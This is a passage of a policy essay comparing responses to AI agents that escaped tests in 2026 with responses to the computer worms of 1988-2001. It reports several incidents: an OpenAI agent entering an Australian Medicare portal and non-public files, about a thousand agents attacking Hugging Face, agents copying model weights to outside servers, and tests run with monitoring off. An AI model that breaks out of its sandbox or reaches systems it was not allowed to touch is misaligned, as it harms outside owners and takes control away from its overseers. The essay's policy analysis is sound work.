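
The case that caused the most diplomatic trouble was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, dates the breach to June, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The portal held totals for health spending, and Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had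 reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The public heard about the breach only on 24 September. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The breach may also have affected three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

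In 2000, members of Congress criticized the FBI for issuing its warning on the ILOVEYOU worm about five hours late. Hours mattered more then because the worm was still spreading. But a government that doesn't know about a break-in for months can't check during that time what else the intruder touched.

### Morris's experiment and OpenAI's

OpenAI lost control of an experiment to measure its agents' hacking skills because it misjudged how well the test environment would contain them. Robert Morris also lost control of an experiment. He wanted to demonstrate weak security and misjudged how fast his worm would copy itself.

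Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told a House hearing that such incidents result from human decisions. "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", he said, and the law can require them to take reasonable care. Morris made the same kind of decision when he programmed one in seven copies of his worm to ignore the others.

However, Morris released his worm onto the internet deliberately and meant it to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test. Morris had also written every method of entry his worm used, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote out the agents' route into Hugging Face. OpenAI could switch off the computers its models ran on, but Morris could not recall a worm that was running on strangers' machines. OpenAI would lose that control if an agent copied its own model to an outside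 server, as agents did with an open-weight model in Palisade's tests.

The difference in intent matters in court. The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he had intended the unauthorized access, even if he had not intended the damage. The Act still requires that intent. Johnson notes that in many of the reported AI cases, no person had asked the agent to break in or suggested it. The Act may therefore not apply to anyone at OpenAI.

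### The hearings

Congress had already discussed AI hacking in December 2025, when Logan Graham of Anthropic testified to two House Homeland Security subcommittees. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. People had chosen those targets, whereas the hearings of autumn 2026 dealt mainly with agents that nobody had told to attack outsiders.

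In August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, with 51 signatures in total, asking for hearings. They wanted to know how the agents had escaped and whether anyone had been watching. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had run some earlier tests with its monitoring switched off.

The Senate hearing took place on 30 September, at least two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The House had held hearings six days after ILOVEYOU appeared, 20 days after Melissa and 41 days after the main Code Red outbreak. The August recess explains part of the difference, though Stephen Horn held his Code Red hearing during an August recess.

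The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* hearing (2026) had five witnesses: Painter; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. No AI developer testified, whereas Microsoft had sent Scott Culp to defend it in 2001. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, said that Altman had declined to come. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

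Hobbhahn wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies while they develop models. He also asked companies to preserve a model's written reasoning so people can check why it acted. Gaudette asked for updated laws on sharing information about attacks and a clearer federal contact for operators under attack. Harris Miller had made a similar request for a coordinator after ILOVEYOU.

Witnesses in the worm years divided the blame among software makers, careless owners and criminals. In the Hugging Face case, one company built the software, ran it and set its task, so there was no outside criminal to blame. Hawley's principle was "if you break it, you pay for it". He planned a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also clarify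 that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

Ohm went further and recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm its agent causes even if the developer was not at fault. Hawley's rule would require a victim to show that the company had taken an unreasonable risk. But Ohm urged strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. A rule with those limits would not have covered most of the damage from Melissa and ILOVEYOU, which was lost working time, and probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach either.

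Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate without controls. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments, which included audits and outside evaluations, "morally binding". Like the promises companies made after the White House meeting of February 2000, they had no legal force.

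Two House Oversight subcommittees held a hearing on 2 December called *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require testing before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. Chilson preferred to start with existing law, especially the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. He said that if this gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, the government could create a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks.

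Nicholas Leiserson of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology asked Congress to help Americans "weather the coming storm" in his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026). He was also concerned about the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) reports that the government had still not put the law into effect.

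Several bills were under discussion by then. One, by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two were pressing for a vote. Two Democrats and a Republican had outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety plans or face civil penalties.

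It is too early to say that governments have responded more slowly to AI hacking than to the worms. The first security law after Melissa came 19 months later and covered only federal agencies. Unlike the laws that followed the worms, the AI bills are aimed at the companies that make the product. Democrats promised investigations and new rules once they took control of the House in January 2027, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announced another hearing for 10 December.

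### Europe's new powers

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which requires a company that builds one of the most powerful models to work out how it could cause harm and make that less likely. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and about outside evaluation and monitoring.

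On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

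The act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If courts disagree, the act will not cover agents that get out during testing, as these did.

### The means available in 2001 and now

Governments now have more ways to act than they did in 2001, though most of them are untested.

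| Means | In 2001 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | No general duty on companies; industries had voluntary centers for sharing reports | EU duty on makers of the most powerful models; US law of 2022 not yet in effect |
| Power to restrict a product | Some limits on exporting encryption; none on ordinary software sold at home | The EU can restrict a model's sale; the US government briefly shut down two models |
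| Limited release | People who found a flaw could keep it quiet until a patch was ready | Companies can give a model to defenders first, but by choice |
| Liability | Licences disclaimed it, and Congress narrowed it further that October | State law may apply; one lawsuit is under way and bills are planned |

A duty to report works only if it falls on someone who knows about the incident. The 2022 act requires attacked organizations to report, but they may not notice a break-in. The developer has records of what its agent did, so it is usually better placed to report, but OpenAI took months to find some of its own cases. A reporting rule for developers would therefore also need to require them to monitor their agents.

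The US government's power over models is less clear. Healey cites an "unprecedented and short-lived federal shutdown" of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as an example of capricious politics. The shutdown also shows that a government can have a model withdrawn quickly when it runs on its maker's servers. Nobody could have withdrawn Windows 2000 that way, because it ran on customers' own machines.

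Limited release, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, depends on the company's goodwill. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, wrote in April that Anthropic had briefed federal officials about the model, but she was more worried about water systems, power distributors and small businesses that can't afford to replace old equipment (Walden 2026, *Former national cyber director*). A head start is little use to them if they can't install the fixes.

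Chilson prefers to rely on the Federal Trade Commission, which already had its powers in 2001. In August 2002 the commission settled a complaint that Microsoft had overstated the security of Passport, its online sign-in service. But that case was about Microsoft's promises, and the commission took no similar action over the flaws that the worms exploited. An AI company that makes few promises about security might also avoid action.

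Liability is also uncertain. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Ohm thought courts could adapt old principles to AI, but he expected confusing decisions and preferred a clear law. Since 2001 the federal hacking law has barred suits over negligently designed software, so a victim who blamed a model's design would need to sue under another law.

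### Whether moderate damage brings reform

The worms are a good example of damage that people could see and survive, and reform followed. Healey writes that companies and policymakers "successfully pushed Microsoft to make massive security changes". The evidence for pressure from companies is stronger than for pressure from policymakers, since Microsoft's customers were threatening to leave and Congress never required the company to do anything.

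Customers may put less pressure on AI companies than they put on Microsoft. Code Red and Nimda hit people who had bought Microsoft's software, while Hugging Face and the Australian government were broken into during tests of OpenAI's unfinished products. Under Ross Anderson's theory, companies take too little care when strangers bear the loss. Even so, OpenAI began publishing its failures within about two months of the Hugging Face disclosure, probably because it feared regulation and a loss of trust.

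Some people think it is better to adapt after harm occurs than to write rules in advance. Adam Thierer made the general case in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, arguing that the commercial internet grew because American officials in the 1990s let people experiment without asking permission and dealt with harms as they appeared. He thought that policies designed around the worst outcomes would prevent the best ones. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made a related argument at the December hearing. He said that a rule takes two or three years to develop, and that by then the technology "will probably look entirely different".

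In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor helping society withstand attacks over limiting who may have powerful models. They warn that such limits would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, and cite the Windows worms as an example of this danger. Healey wants flexible, "AI-friendly" rules and advises defenders to rely on governments as little as possible.

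The worms support this view only in part. A detailed rule written in 1995 would soon have become outdated, but a general requirement to ship software with safe default settings would have helped against macro viruses, email scripts and Code Red. Such a requirement would have caused some disruption, since the firewall that Microsoft turned on in 2004 interfered with dozens of applications, but it would hardly have stopped the internet from developing.

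Others doubt that there will be time to learn from moderate harm. Hobbhahn told the senators that the agent incidents were "our warning shots" and that next time "we may not be so lucky". Kokotajlo thinks the harm could be much larger. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* he estimated that about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face, and he expected groups hundreds of times larger if companies automate AI research. People would then have to rely on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of such automation by the end of 2028. Ohm argued that the country can't wait years for a complete set of AI laws.

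Repair after the worms was slow by this standard. Microsoft took 37 months after Code Red to turn on the Windows firewall. In early 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would grow more than 200-fold in 37 months, and at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, about 25-fold. Nobody knows whether either trend will last. But Burlison's two or three years are a problem for both sides, because a rule written now may be out of date when it takes effect, and one that lawmakers start writing after a disaster will come years too late.

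Open-weight models make it riskier for governments to wait. Microsoft could repair Windows after the worms because its customers wanted the repairs. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one, and no government can recall every copy. Limits on models that run on company servers therefore delay attackers only for the months it takes an open-weight model to catch up.

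Defenders can still better secure the computers under attack. Gaudette described an attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker toward the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette told the senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.
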